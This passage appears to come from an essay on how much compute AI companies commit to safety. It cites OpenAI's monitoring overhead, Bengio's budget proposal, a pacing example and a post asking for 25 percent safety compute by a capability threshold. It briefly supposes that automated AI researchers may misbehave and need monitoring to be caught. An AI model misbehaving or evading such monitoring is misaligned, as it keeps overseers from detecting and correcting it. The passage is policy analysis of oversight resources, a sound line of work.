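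In August 2026, OpenAI announced another 20 percent figure, this one for the extra compute its new safety monitoring needs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Monitoring could help people catch automated researchers that misbehave, but it doesn't produce methods for aligning the next system.

Outsiders have also proposed commitments. Gan notes that in 2024 Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Dean and Larsen give an example in which pacing reduces capabilities research from 66 to 20 percent of a company's compute. If the pace of research varies with the square root of its compute, as in Gan's scenario, capabilities would advance at a little over half their previous speed, at least at first. In Dean and Larsen's example, 51 percent of the compute then serves customers, so most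 of the compute taken from capabilities research does not go to alignment.

ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, asks companies to give safety a quarter of their compute by the time their models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169, and the post cites an estimate of 210 for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. The post bases the 25 percent partly on what nuclear plants spend on safety, which is weak evidence of what alignment needs. It concedes that 25 percent is not enough, but argues that companies might accept it and that it would set a useful precedent. A promise of this kind could provide plenty of compute for experiments, but a company could keep it without hiring a single extra person to check the results.
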